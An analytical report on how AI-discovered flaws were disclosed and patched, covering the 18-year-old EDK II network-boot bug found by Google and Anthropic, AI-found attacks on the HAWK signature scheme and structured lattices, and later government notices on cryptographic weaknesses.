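Google and Anthropic each used AI to find CVE-2026-97631, a flaw in the code that starts most of the world's servers. They found it three to four months apart. TianoCore, the open-source project responsible for that code, added a fix on 15 October 2026. In early December, updates for most servers were still on their way, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Owners of affected servers have had to wait much longer than PHP users, many of whom could install their fix on the day the PHP team released it.

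### Firmware, EDK II and network booting

Firmware is software stored on a device's own chips. On a server, it prepares the hardware, then finds and starts the operating system. The current standard for this kind of firmware is UEFI, which replaced BIOS, though manufacturers often still call it BIOS. UEFI firmware also runs Secure Boot, a check that blocks any operating system without a trusted signature. Attackers value this early stage because none of the operating system's defences exist yet (Kershaw, 2026, *This Week In Security*).

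Few server makers write all of this code themselves. TianoCore's EDK II is a free implementation of UEFI, and the firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix build their products on it. Server makers adapt those products, or EDK II itself, to their own machines. Microsoft maintains a separate version of EDK II called Project Mu. A mistake in EDK II can therefore end up in servers from many competing companies.

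The flaw is in the part of EDK II that handles network booting, where a machine loads its operating system from another computer instead of its own disk. Data centre operators depend on this to install or rebuild thousands of identical servers without visiting them. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), many servers try network booting first every time they power on.

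### An old mistake in code without a maintainer

EDK II's network-boot driver does not properly check the length of certain error messages that arrive over the network. An attacker who can reach a machine during a network boot can crash it without a password. If the attacker also knows exactly which firmware the machine runs, they may be able to run their own code before Secure Boot checks anything. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

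That score overstates the danger for most people. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) says ordinary home and office users need not worry, because the attack depends on network booting, works only for a few moments and has to be adapted to the target's hardware. Red Hat says machines that boot from a local disk or are already running are not exposed through this route. Data centres are at greater risk. *Critical UEFI Firmware Flaw Could Expose Millions of Servers* (Baran, 2026) points out that their tools network-boot a machine each time they rebuild it, which gives an attacker repeated chances.

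Early reports called the flaw 16 years old because they dated it to November 2010, when developers carried the faulty code into the part that handles IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. Google and Anthropic later traced the mistake to April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers had revised the code four times since then, auditors had reviewed it, and several projects had tested it with large amounts of malformed input.

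People also had a recent reason to examine this package of networking code, because in January 2024 the security firm Quarkslab disclosed nine flaws in it, known together as PixieFail. But the package has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). In February 2026 TianoCore ranked it as the project's most urgent unmaintained package. The industry puts this code in nearly every server but did not supply a maintainer for more than three years, which seems a bigger failure than overlooking a small mistake in a length calculation.

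### Two discoveries

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 using a review system built on the company's Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. The team then built a working attack in its lab and used it to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot enabled.

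In early September an unreleased Anthropic research model found the same flaw by reading the code, without crash records or testing tools. It also wrote a fix, tests, versions of the fix for older releases, and rules for detecting an attack. Anthropic's researchers verified this work before the fix went to the maintainers. For a package that nobody looked after, a finished fix was probably the most useful thing a finder could send.

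| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The mistake enters the code. |
| May 2026 | Google finds the flaw. |
| Early September | Anthropic finds it. |
| 15 October | TianoCore merges the fix into EDK II's public code. |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory. |
| 26 October | Microsoft has the fix in Project Mu. |
| 11 to 13 November | HPE, a large server maker, builds fixed firmware for several product lines. |
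| Late November | Google publishes its technical analysis. |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its own account. |
| January 2027 | Planned date of disclosure |

Google found the flaw no later than May 31 and Anthropic no earlier than September 1, so the discoveries were at least 93 days apart. MadRobot writes that the two companies found it at about the same time, which is somewhat loose.

Anthropic told TianoCore's maintainers about the flaw between early September and 15 October. It may have done so by mid-September, because the advisory describes the affected code as it stood on 14 September. MadRobot adds that Anthropic is working with server makers, including Supermicro, though some of that work may have started only after the flaw became public.

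It is less clear when Google reported the flaw, and to whom. If it had told TianoCore in May and applied its usual 90-day deadline, the flaw would have become public by 29 August. The flaw was not public by then, so Google must have reported it later, allowed more time or set no deadline. Google also runs many servers, and a team that knew of the flaw in May could have begun protecting them months before other cloud companies heard of it.

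Both companies describe their discoveries as independent, so Anthropic presumably had not heard of Google's discovery when its model found the flaw. Either company may have learned of the other's report before October. If both reported to TianoCore, its maintainers would have been the first to notice the overlap. They would have had good reason to tell everyone bound by the embargo, since keeping a flaw secret until January looks much riskier once a second party has found it.

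### How the fix became public early

Disclosure was supposed to wait until January, according to Kershaw, but AMI posted the fix in a public pull request. TianoCore merged the fix into the public code on 15 October and published its advisory a week later. Kershaw called this a broken embargo. It is unclear whether AMI acted by mistake or thought the fix could go in unnoticed.

Attackers could learn little from the rumour that began the leak of the PHP flaws, but far more from AMI's pull request, which contained the fix itself. PHP's users also had a release to install the next day, whereas most server owners had nothing to install for weeks. These owners also had no official warning during the seven days before the advisory, although anyone monitoring EDK II's code could study the change.

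Baran reported on 28 October that the advisory still read "Not patched currently", 13 days after TianoCore had merged the fix. A server maker relying on the advisory could reasonably have concluded that there was no fix yet to add to its own firmware.

AMI's usual process would have kept the fix private for longer. According to a company statement reproduced in CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024), AMI sends its customers an advisory and fixes under a non-disclosure agreement, then waits for them to build the fixes into their products before publishing. In 2026 the fix became public before most of AMI's customers could have finished that work.

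Some wider sharing was unavoidable, because a firmware supplier can't protect anyone until its customers have built and shipped the update. Kershaw describes the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set how far recipients may pass information on. TLP:AMBER lets an organisation share a report with clients who need to know. That suits a company like AMI, but it also lets each supplier share the report with many more companies that the finder has never dealt with, and the labels have no legal force.

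The early publicity does not seem to have led to attacks. Nobody had reported any by 2 December, 48 days after the merge. This is weaker evidence than it would be for a website flaw, because ordinary security software can miss code that runs before the operating system. A public forecasting system gave the flaw a 1.7% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, which is higher than for about 78% of known vulnerabilities. Three public code repositories claimed to contain an exploit, but ThreatRoundup warns that fake exploits are common.

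### From EDK II to a running server

A fix in EDK II has to pass through several organisations before it protects a physical server. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months, and ThreatRoundup reports that Anthropic estimates 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes in general. The table lists the steps, with a rough estimate of each delay in the last column. The estimates for the final two steps are based on very little data.

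| Step | Evidence | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| EDK II to firmware suppliers | Microsoft had the fix in Project Mu 11 days after the merge. | Days to weeks |
| Firmware suppliers to server makers' updates | HPE's fixed builds came 27 to 29 days after the merge. In another case, Cisco's statement came five months after it was told. | One to five months |
| Server makers to operators' approval | Operators have to test each update on their own equipment. | Weeks to months |
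| Approval to individual machines | Someone has to restart every server. | Days to a year, or never |

HPE's four weeks, which cover the first two steps together, look fast, but HPE may have started work before the merge if it had early notice. A build date is the day a company assembled the software, and customers may have received it later.

AMI and Cisco differed widely in how quickly they responded to an earlier UEFI flaw that affected both. CERT/CC notified both companies on 8 April 2026, according to a note by its analyst Vijay Sarvepalli. AMI's statement is dated the next day, and Cisco's 7 September, 152 days after the notice. Cisco's servers had a variation of the flaw, which may explain some of the delay.

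PixieFail is a closer comparison, because it affected the same networking code. CERT/CC notified the firmware suppliers on 3 August 2023 and most server makers 11 days later, but it did not notify Cisco until 4 December. When the flaws became public on 16 January 2024, the suppliers had known for 166 days and Cisco for 43. Insyde had already given its customers fixes for most of the nine flaws, but two days after publication Intel still described its updates as "pending". When CERT/CC last revised its note in October 2024, it listed the status of 16 of the 23 companies, including Dell, HPE and Lenovo, as unknown. Some of them may have fixed their products without telling CERT/CC, but someone choosing which servers to update first could not have learned this from the note.

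Operators also have good reasons to be slow to install firmware updates. The hosts of a podcast from Eclypsium, a firmware security company, say a vendor may bundle a few security fixes into a broad update that also changes settings or causes compatibility problems. The operator then has to retest everything, and a bad firmware update can be much harder to reverse than a bad website update. Cloud companies also have to move customers' work off each server before restarting it. If a company can restart 1% of its servers a day, it needs 100 days to restart them all, even if nothing goes wrong.

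Many older machines will get the fix later or never. Supermicro has published updated firmware for individual models, but offers it for many of its older boards only on request. Kershaw cites the security researcher HD Moore, who expects this to be a "forever" bug in machines that manufacturers no longer support.

Fixes reach virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out, in fewer steps because these machines often use a version of EDK II that comes as an ordinary software package. Amazon fixed one version of its Linux distribution on 30 October, while the stable releases of Debian and Ubuntu still lacked a completed fix in early December. Installing a fixed package protects the virtual machines that use it but not the physical server underneath, so a customer could easily overestimate how much was fixed.

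While they wait for new firmware, operators can switch off network booting on machines that start from a local disk, isolate the network used for installing servers, and filter out oversized error messages before they reach that network. A cloud company that heard of the flaw in September could therefore have protected itself that month. This is a good argument for including data-centre operators in an embargo from the start instead of telling only the companies that write firmware.

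### Why 30 or 90 days fits badly

Like Quillzip's maintainers, TianoCore can write a fix but can't install it on anyone's machines. A deadline can therefore speed up TianoCore's fix without getting server makers or operators to act any faster.

To show how the standard windows would have applied here, we assume that Anthropic reported the flaw on 14 September, the date attached to the affected code. If it reported the flaw on another day, the later dates would shift too.

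| Days after the report | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | A 30-day window ends. |
| 31 | TianoCore merges the fix. |
| 38 | TianoCore publishes its advisory. |
| 58 to 60 | HPE builds fixed firmware. |
| 90 | A 90-day window ends. |
| 109 to 139 | January, the planned time of disclosure |
| 213 to 396 | 6 to 12 months after the merge, when Anthropic's estimate suggests the fix will reach deployed servers |

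A 30-day deadline would have come one day before the fix and four weeks before HPE's first builds. A 90-day deadline would have given HPE time to finish, but many other server makers and most operators would still have been exposed. By Anthropic's estimate, even January would have been too early for most machines.

January was also later than Anthropic's ordinary rules allow, which suggests that someone had agreed to more time. Under its policy for reports sent before 2027, a report from 14 September would normally become public after 90 days, or 104 with an extension. Anthropic's exception for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to deploy would permit the extra time, and server firmware is a clear example of both.

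That exception covers the disclosure date. Anthropic could also have delayed the full technical details, which normally follow 45 days after a patch, but it published its account 46 days after the merge. The 45th day was a Sunday, so the company appears to have followed its normal schedule, even though it expected deployment to take at least six months. This was probably reasonable, because anyone could already read the fix and the advisory, and Google had published its own analysis the week before. Waiting another four months would have withheld a useful explanation from defenders while attackers could get most of it elsewhere.

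Most of the danger for slow operators comes from the length of the supply chain, and the broken embargo made it somewhat worse. Take a server whose owner installs the fix in April 2027, six months after the merge. If outsiders take 180 days on average to find the flaw, the rediscovery model used earlier for Quillzip, again counting from 14 September, gives an expected exposure of about 185 days with the fix public from 15 October. Keeping the fix private until 1 January would have reduced this to about 131 days. If outsiders take 30 days on average, the reduction is only from 194 days to 184.

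The embargo mattered more to operators who install firmware promptly. If server makers had used the extra months to prepare their updates, these operators could have installed them soon after the January announcement. Instead, they had to wait for each manufacturer's update while the fix was already public.

Finders could adapt deadlines to firmware by setting two of them. The shared project would have 30 or 60 days to produce a fix, which would then go privately to firmware suppliers and server makers. The finders would publish it after a further fixed period. This would keep pressure on the shared project without exposing everyone else as soon as the fix was finished. But dozens of companies would have the fix during the second period, and any of them could leak it, as AMI did. Extra time also isn't enough by itself, since some vendors had no updates ready for PixieFail after more than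 five months.

### What one double discovery can tell us

ThreatRoundup reports that EDK II's maintainers now argue that secrecy achieves little when someone else's AI can easily find the same flaw. This case supports part of that argument, because human reviewers missed the flaw for 18 years and then two companies found it within about four months. The rate of rediscovery was close to zero for most of those years and seems to have jumped when models became good enough to spot the mistake, so the Quillzip model, which assumes a constant rate, fits this flaw badly.

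The time between the two discoveries also matters. A 90-day embargo that began on the day Google found the flaw would have ended before Anthropic's model found it, while an embargo lasting until January would still have been in force. This favours deadlines over open-ended secrecy. Anthropic's discovery was harmless, but attackers may also have found the flaw, and they would not have reported it.

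Neither discovery shows that the flaw could be found with few resources. Google used a specialised system and a team of firmware engineers, and Anthropic used a model that nobody outside the company could get. EDK II is also written mostly in C, and the inexpensive models in AISLE's test missed most of the flaws in C code. Wiz and Calif both found the same PHP flaw with generally available models, which is better evidence that an ordinary attacker could find such flaws.

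A single case can't show how often the two companies find the same flaws, because people rarely hear about flaws that only one company found. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many flaws each company found in EDK II and how many both found. Two sets of invented figures show how much these counts matter.

| | Small searches | Large searches |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Google found | 2 | 50 |
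| Flaws Anthropic found | 2 | 40 |
| Flaws both found | 1 | 1 |
| Share of Google's flaws that Anthropic also found | 50% | 2% |
| Estimated number of flaws that such searches could find | 4 | 2,000 |

The last row multiplies the two companies' totals and divides by the overlap, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes every flaw is equally easy to find, which is not true of software. Easy flaws tend to appear on both lists, so the method will usually underestimate how many remain.

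If the small searches are closer to the truth, another laboratory would have an even chance of finding an embargoed EDK II flaw, so the embargo would be a poor choice. If the large searches are closer, nearly all embargoed flaws would stay secret from the other laboratory, and the maintainers would be wrong to give up on secrecy because of one exception. Google and Anthropic could find out which is closer by comparing their private lists through TianoCore or CERT/CC. This comparison would measure only how often two well-equipped companies find the same flaws, but it would be a much better basis for a disclosure deadline than this one case.

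## Attacks on cryptographic designs reviewed before publication

TianoCore's maintainers could fix their flaw by correcting a faulty length check, although the fix is taking months to reach servers. A flaw in a cryptographic design is in the mathematics, so every correct implementation has it and no single vendor can patch it. Users have to switch to larger keys or a different design, and both ends of a connection have to support the replacement before either can use it.

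*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) treats coding errors separately from design flaws. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found coding errors in the encryption libraries OpenSSL and wolfSSL that their maintainers could patch like any other bug. Anthropic's models then found weaknesses in cryptographic designs themselves, and the company showed two of these results privately to outside cryptographers before publishing them.

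### Key strength and post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers measure the strength of a key in bits. A key has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces an attacker's work by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

RSA, which secures many online systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two secret prime factors. A quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could do this quickly using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built a large enough one, but anyone can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it if one is built. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary attacks. The US standards institute NIST has standardised ML-KEM, which lets two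 computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that prove who issued a message or a piece of software.

Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces with very many dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that researchers believe certain problems about these grids are hard even for quantum computers. Designers often give a grid extra structure to make the schemes more efficient. This structure may also help attackers, and both of Anthropic's attacks exploit it.

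### The attack on HAWK

An international team that included researchers at Leiden University developed HAWK, a signature scheme with compact keys. NIST called for additional signature designs in 2022, and its *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among them. Nobody had deployed it. NIST had identified HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as its main risk, a concern quoted in a message in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

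A HAWK public key is a disguised version of a very regular grid, or lattice, and the private key undoes the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that anyone who knew a suitable hidden symmetry of the grid could halve the number of security bits, but nobody knew of one that worked against HAWK until Mythos Preview found it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped with project management.

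Van Gent thinks only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says people had already found the right direction, which is often harder than taking the last step. The $100,000 therefore paid for the end of a line of work that others had published. An attacker could have read the same papers and finished the work.

Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that recovering a HAWK-512 key takes 2¹⁰⁸ operations, down from 2¹⁵⁰, and that recovering a HAWK-1024 key takes 2¹⁸², down from 2²⁸⁸. These are reductions of 28% and 37% in bits of security, so Anthropic's statement that the attack halved HAWK's key strength is a simplification. The dimension of the hardest problem the attacker must solve comes closer to halving. For HAWK-512, the attacker now has to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice (a regular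 grid of points) of 257 dimensions, while the best earlier attack worked with blocks of dimension 452.

HAWK-512 was still safe in practice. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about ten million years to complete 2¹⁰⁸ of them. The researchers recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server, but that version existed only as a practice target for codebreakers. However, restoring HAWK's strength meant roughly doubling the size of its keys. One participant on NIST's mailing list had already noted that the largest version was about as bulky as ML-DSA, the standard HAWK was meant to complement, so a bigger HAWK would have little advantage.

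### What notice the designers and NIST received

The mailing-list times below come from *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), a security vendor's account of the thread.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | NIST's forum discusses HAWK's advance to the third round. |
| June | Anthropic shares the attack with HAWK's designers, who help verify it. |
| 17 July | Date on a draft of a weaker attack, which Hengyi Luo later says GPT-5.6 produced |
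| 28 July | Anthropic publishes its attack and posts it to NIST's public mailing list. |
| About 5 hours after the post | A cryptographer replies that the result checks out independently. |
| About 17 hours after the post | The designers withdraw HAWK. |
| 30 July | Two researchers in Bordeaux submit another attack. |

The designers had between 28 and 57 days' notice, depending on which day in June they were told. That gave them weeks to check the mathematics and consider whether a larger version was worth saving, so their withdrawal was less sudden than it looks.

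It is less clear whether NIST had advance notice. The attack appeared on its public mailing list on the day of publication, but Anthropic had also given advance copies to unnamed US government partners, which may have included NIST. A lack of notice would have done little harm, because NIST was still collecting evidence about the candidates and had no users to warn.

The private period overlapped with someone else's discovery. Luo's attack reduced HAWK-512 to a puzzle in 385 dimensions, which improved on the earlier 452 but was weaker than Anthropic's 257. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026) describes the Bordeaux attack, which also reaches 385. Mureau and Pellet-Mary submitted the paper two days after Anthropic published, so they had probably done most of the work beforehand. As with PHP, the overlap can't establish a general rate of rediscovery, especially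 since NIST had asked researchers to examine this part of HAWK.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that an internal research version of Claude found. Three support the security of lattice-based systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

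Many people already depend on ML-KEM. Most web servers and browsers support it, as do the messaging services Signal and iMessage, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM. ML-DSA is less common, though some systems have begun using it to sign software and certificates.

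The new attack matters because of how its cost grows. Structured lattices consist of blocks of size n. With older attacks, doubling n roughly doubles the number of bits of security. With the new one, if the number of blocks stays the same, the cost is roughly

n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²)

where c is a constant. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the exponent from 64c to only 81c, so larger blocks add much less protection than designers had assumed.

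ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the two standards, so c in the formula must be at least about 16. The table below uses c = 16 and compares the new attack with a hypothetical older one that needs 2^(n/2) operations.

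| Block size n | Older attack | New attack with c = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

In this example, the new attack needs less computation than the older method only when the blocks are more than 16 times the size in the standards. At the standard size, the older method needs far less computation, but still far too much to be practical. Computer scientists call an algorithm like this "galactic", meaning that its advantage appears only at sizes nobody will ever use.

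The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards also reach higher security levels by adding more blocks of the same size, which helps protect them because the new attack requires much more computation as the number of blocks rises. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose update appears in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce this growth in computation.

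In the example, c would have to fall from 16 to 2 before the new attack matched the older one at the standard block size. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but the review group expects improvements soon. Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards. That seems fair, since the discovery changes nothing for users today but removes one reason for trusting the design.

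### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

In July Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model broke a cryptographic system in real use, and said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry. HAWK's designers could speak for HAWK, but no one could speak for lattice mathematics as a whole. On 16 November Anthropic shared the new results with several cryptographers who, as members of the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the results.

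The group has 21 members. Nineteen list a university or public research institute as their affiliation, among them Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Chris Peikert of Michigan and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT. The other two list IBM Research and the cryptography company QEDIT. Members serve in a personal capacity. They advise on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people it affects and prepare systems to withstand it.

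The group's role resembles that of a coordinator such as CERT/CC, but with far fewer rules. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, notes that the group has not explained how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. It has not published a disclosure deadline. No member lists a browser maker or content-delivery company as an affiliation, though such companies would have to carry out much of any emergency change.

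The group's independence can also be questioned. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer and co-author of the HAWK paper, announced the group, though he said it was not an Anthropic group. Its assessment plays down the practical importance of Anthropic's most prominent result, so it does not seem intended to favour the company. Some members specialise in lattices, which qualifies them to judge the attack but also gives them a professional interest in lattice cryptography surviving it.

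Much of the checking could be done without the group. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematical reasoning, and had already stated in its paper that the attack was impractical against ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The reviewers' most useful contribution was trying to make the attack more efficient. Before estimating the resources it would need, they used AI models to optimise it, which is what a capable attacker would try first. Two weeks of this work can't rule out a better attack, but it makes a quick and simple improvement less likely.

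The reviewers also recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Someone who had read only that AI had weakened the new standards might have stopped the move. The reviewers advised adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rely on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. They asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if some are less efficient.

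The group asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent attacking each one, which could improve future reviews. If a company says only that it found no attack, outsiders can't tell whether its model worked on the problem for an hour or a month.

### How the rumours spread

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 | Anthropic shares the lattice results with several cryptographers. |
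| 25 | Aaronson writes that he is "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI have at least one "bombshell" relevant to codebreaking. |
| 27 | He adds that the result he has specific information about poses no imminent danger to deployed systems. |
| 28 to 29 | Weis links to the review group's website, which lists a forthcoming statement. Elon Musk repeats a rumour that an AI lab has broken RSA. |
| 30, morning | Germany's cybersecurity agency says it is reviewing claims of a break in RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. |
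| 30, later | Anthropic publishes the papers, and the group publishes its assessment. |

*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes widespread fear that a laboratory had cracked RSA, which would have exposed systems in use at the time. The lattice attack does not affect RSA, and it needs a quantum computer.

America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) traces this speculation to October, before Anthropic shared the results, so secrecy did not start it. Other work made the rumour easier to believe. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, mentions that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, and that Google DeepMind had reported two weaknesses in systems with 1,024-bit RSA keys. Both concerned RSA, though neither involved a fast new way to factor numbers.

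Secrecy probably helped the rumours grow. People outside the review knew something existed but not what it was, and the website's promise of a statement gave them something to speculate about. Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions about the group or the rumours. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation claimed the company had twice postponed publication as speculation increased, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written news report. If he is right, the delays gave the false version more time to spread.

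The paper's title leaked through a cryptographic hash. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had heard about the result in a briefing, posted the hash so that he could later prove he had known the title. Michael DeBono then used Gemini and Claude Fable to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws also uses hashes, but they are hashes of complete reports, which are much harder to guess than a title.

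Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, took the title to mean that the structured lattice problems were no longer hard for quantum computers, though he expected the attack to be impractical. When the paper appeared, he saw that the computing resources needed also rose steeply with the number of blocks, and he became more cautious about the effect on real encryption. Aaronson, an expert, had drawn a stronger conclusion from the title alone than the paper supported, so it is not surprising that people with even less information imagined something worse.

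Aaronson did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours began. The objection is a good one, because the usual reason for an embargo did not apply: no vendor was preparing a fix, and nobody could have used the attack. The delay mainly protected the quality of the first public explanation, and by 25 November the reviewers had already had nine days. Publishing then, with a note that an outside assessment would follow, would probably have caused less confusion than waiting five more days.

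Open review can be about as fast as Anthropic's 14-day private review. Keyfactor, a digital-security company, records that on 31 July someone publicly posted a claimed result that would have undermined ML-KEM, ML-DSA and other lattice schemes. Other researchers refuted it by 15 August, 15 days later. The false claim was public during that time, but anyone could read the argument and look for the mistake.

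Anthropic could also have kept the paper private and stated that it concerned neither RSA nor any practical attack. That would have revealed almost nothing about the method. But a company that denies false rumours will find it harder to stay silent about a true one. This concern is real because separate weaknesses in internet encryption became known in December.

### If a standard in daily use failed

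HAWK was an easy case for private disclosure because its designers could remove the danger by withdrawing it, and no website or phone had to change. ML-KEM's designers cannot withdraw it from the browsers, servers and messaging services that use it. By 1 December NIST had made no statement about the lattice results, and the review group did not say whether NIST had seen them in advance. In an emergency, NIST and the companies that control browsers and large networks would need to be among the first to know.

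An embargo would protect users of a cryptographic design less completely than it protects users of software with a bug. Patching a server stops future attacks on it, but replacing ML-KEM would not protect messages that someone had already recorded. Each week of secret preparation would add to the traffic that an attacker could later read. Breaking a signature scheme, by contrast, lets an attacker forge signatures but does not reveal old messages.

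The companies would also struggle to prepare unnoticed. If a major browser suddenly stopped using ML-KEM, cryptographers would guess why, much as attackers can find a flaw by studying the patch that fixes it. A rushed change is also risky, and Ryan advises users to do nothing about the current result because a mistake made while hurriedly replacing keys is a greater danger than the attack.

Software makers usually pair ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both to read a message. If someone broke ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, the older method would still protect the traffic until a quantum computer could break it. This would give companies time to replace ML-KEM without an urgent embargo, but only where the pairing is already in place.

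They would also need a replacement to switch to. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows extra time for flaws that require a new technical specification, but a few extra weeks would not be enough to create one. NIST's search for additional signature schemes began in 2022 and still had nine candidates in May 2026. Of the review group's recommendations, its request for more varied standards is therefore the most important to act on before anyone finds a practical attack.

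## Weaknesses in internet encryption reported to the US government

On 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic published its lattice papers, the US government announced that AI companies had privately reported other weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their unreleased models had found these weaknesses. Nobody has officially named the affected systems. Fixing the weaknesses means moving much of the internet to different cryptography, which takes years, so people know that the weaknesses exist long before most systems are safe.

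### From OpenAI's instruction to the joint statement

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold, according to Reuters' sources. |
| November, reportedly the 12th | OpenAI tells its researchers to avoid work that might break cryptography. |
| 30 November | The Information reports the instruction. |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Three US government bodies confirm the companies' reports. Eight technology companies support the move. |
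| 3 December | The *Financial Times* reports that private findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms a new discovery. |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic publish their joint statement. |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering controls on AI cryptography research. |
| 8 December | The NSA says it isn't slowing AI. |

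Rumours of an AI breakthrough in codebreaking were already spreading when The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had "recently" told researchers to avoid such work. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that Chen also wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment. OpenAI may already have found a weakness by then, though the instruction looked like a precaution at the time.

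The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems. It addressed its notice to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which handle classified and military information. In a separate statement that day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then backed a faster migration. Eddy (2026), in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*, counts nine companies, but most reports list these eight.

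Many readers connected the notice with the lattice papers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented it as a response to them, although urging faster adoption of the new standards would have been an odd response to doubts about them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, were more careful and noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left its lattice-based standards unchanged. The joint statement settled the question three days later.

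### The joint statement, claim by claim

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same text on their own websites.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models were involved in finding the weaknesses | US officials confirm that AI companies reported discoveries | Which models, and how much people helped |
| The two companies made their discoveries separately | Nothing | Everything, including whether they found the same weakness |
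| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | The NCSC calls the discovery new and valid | The mathematics itself |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | The US government is moving its own classified systems to them | That the attack does not extend to them |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | US and UK officials agree | How much an attack would cost |
| The companies reported promptly | Only that they reported | The dates of discovery and report |
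| They consulted the government on what to disclose and when | Officials say they consulted the companies about the threat | Who had the final say |
| They will move their own systems by mid-2027 | The encryption on their public services | Their internal systems |
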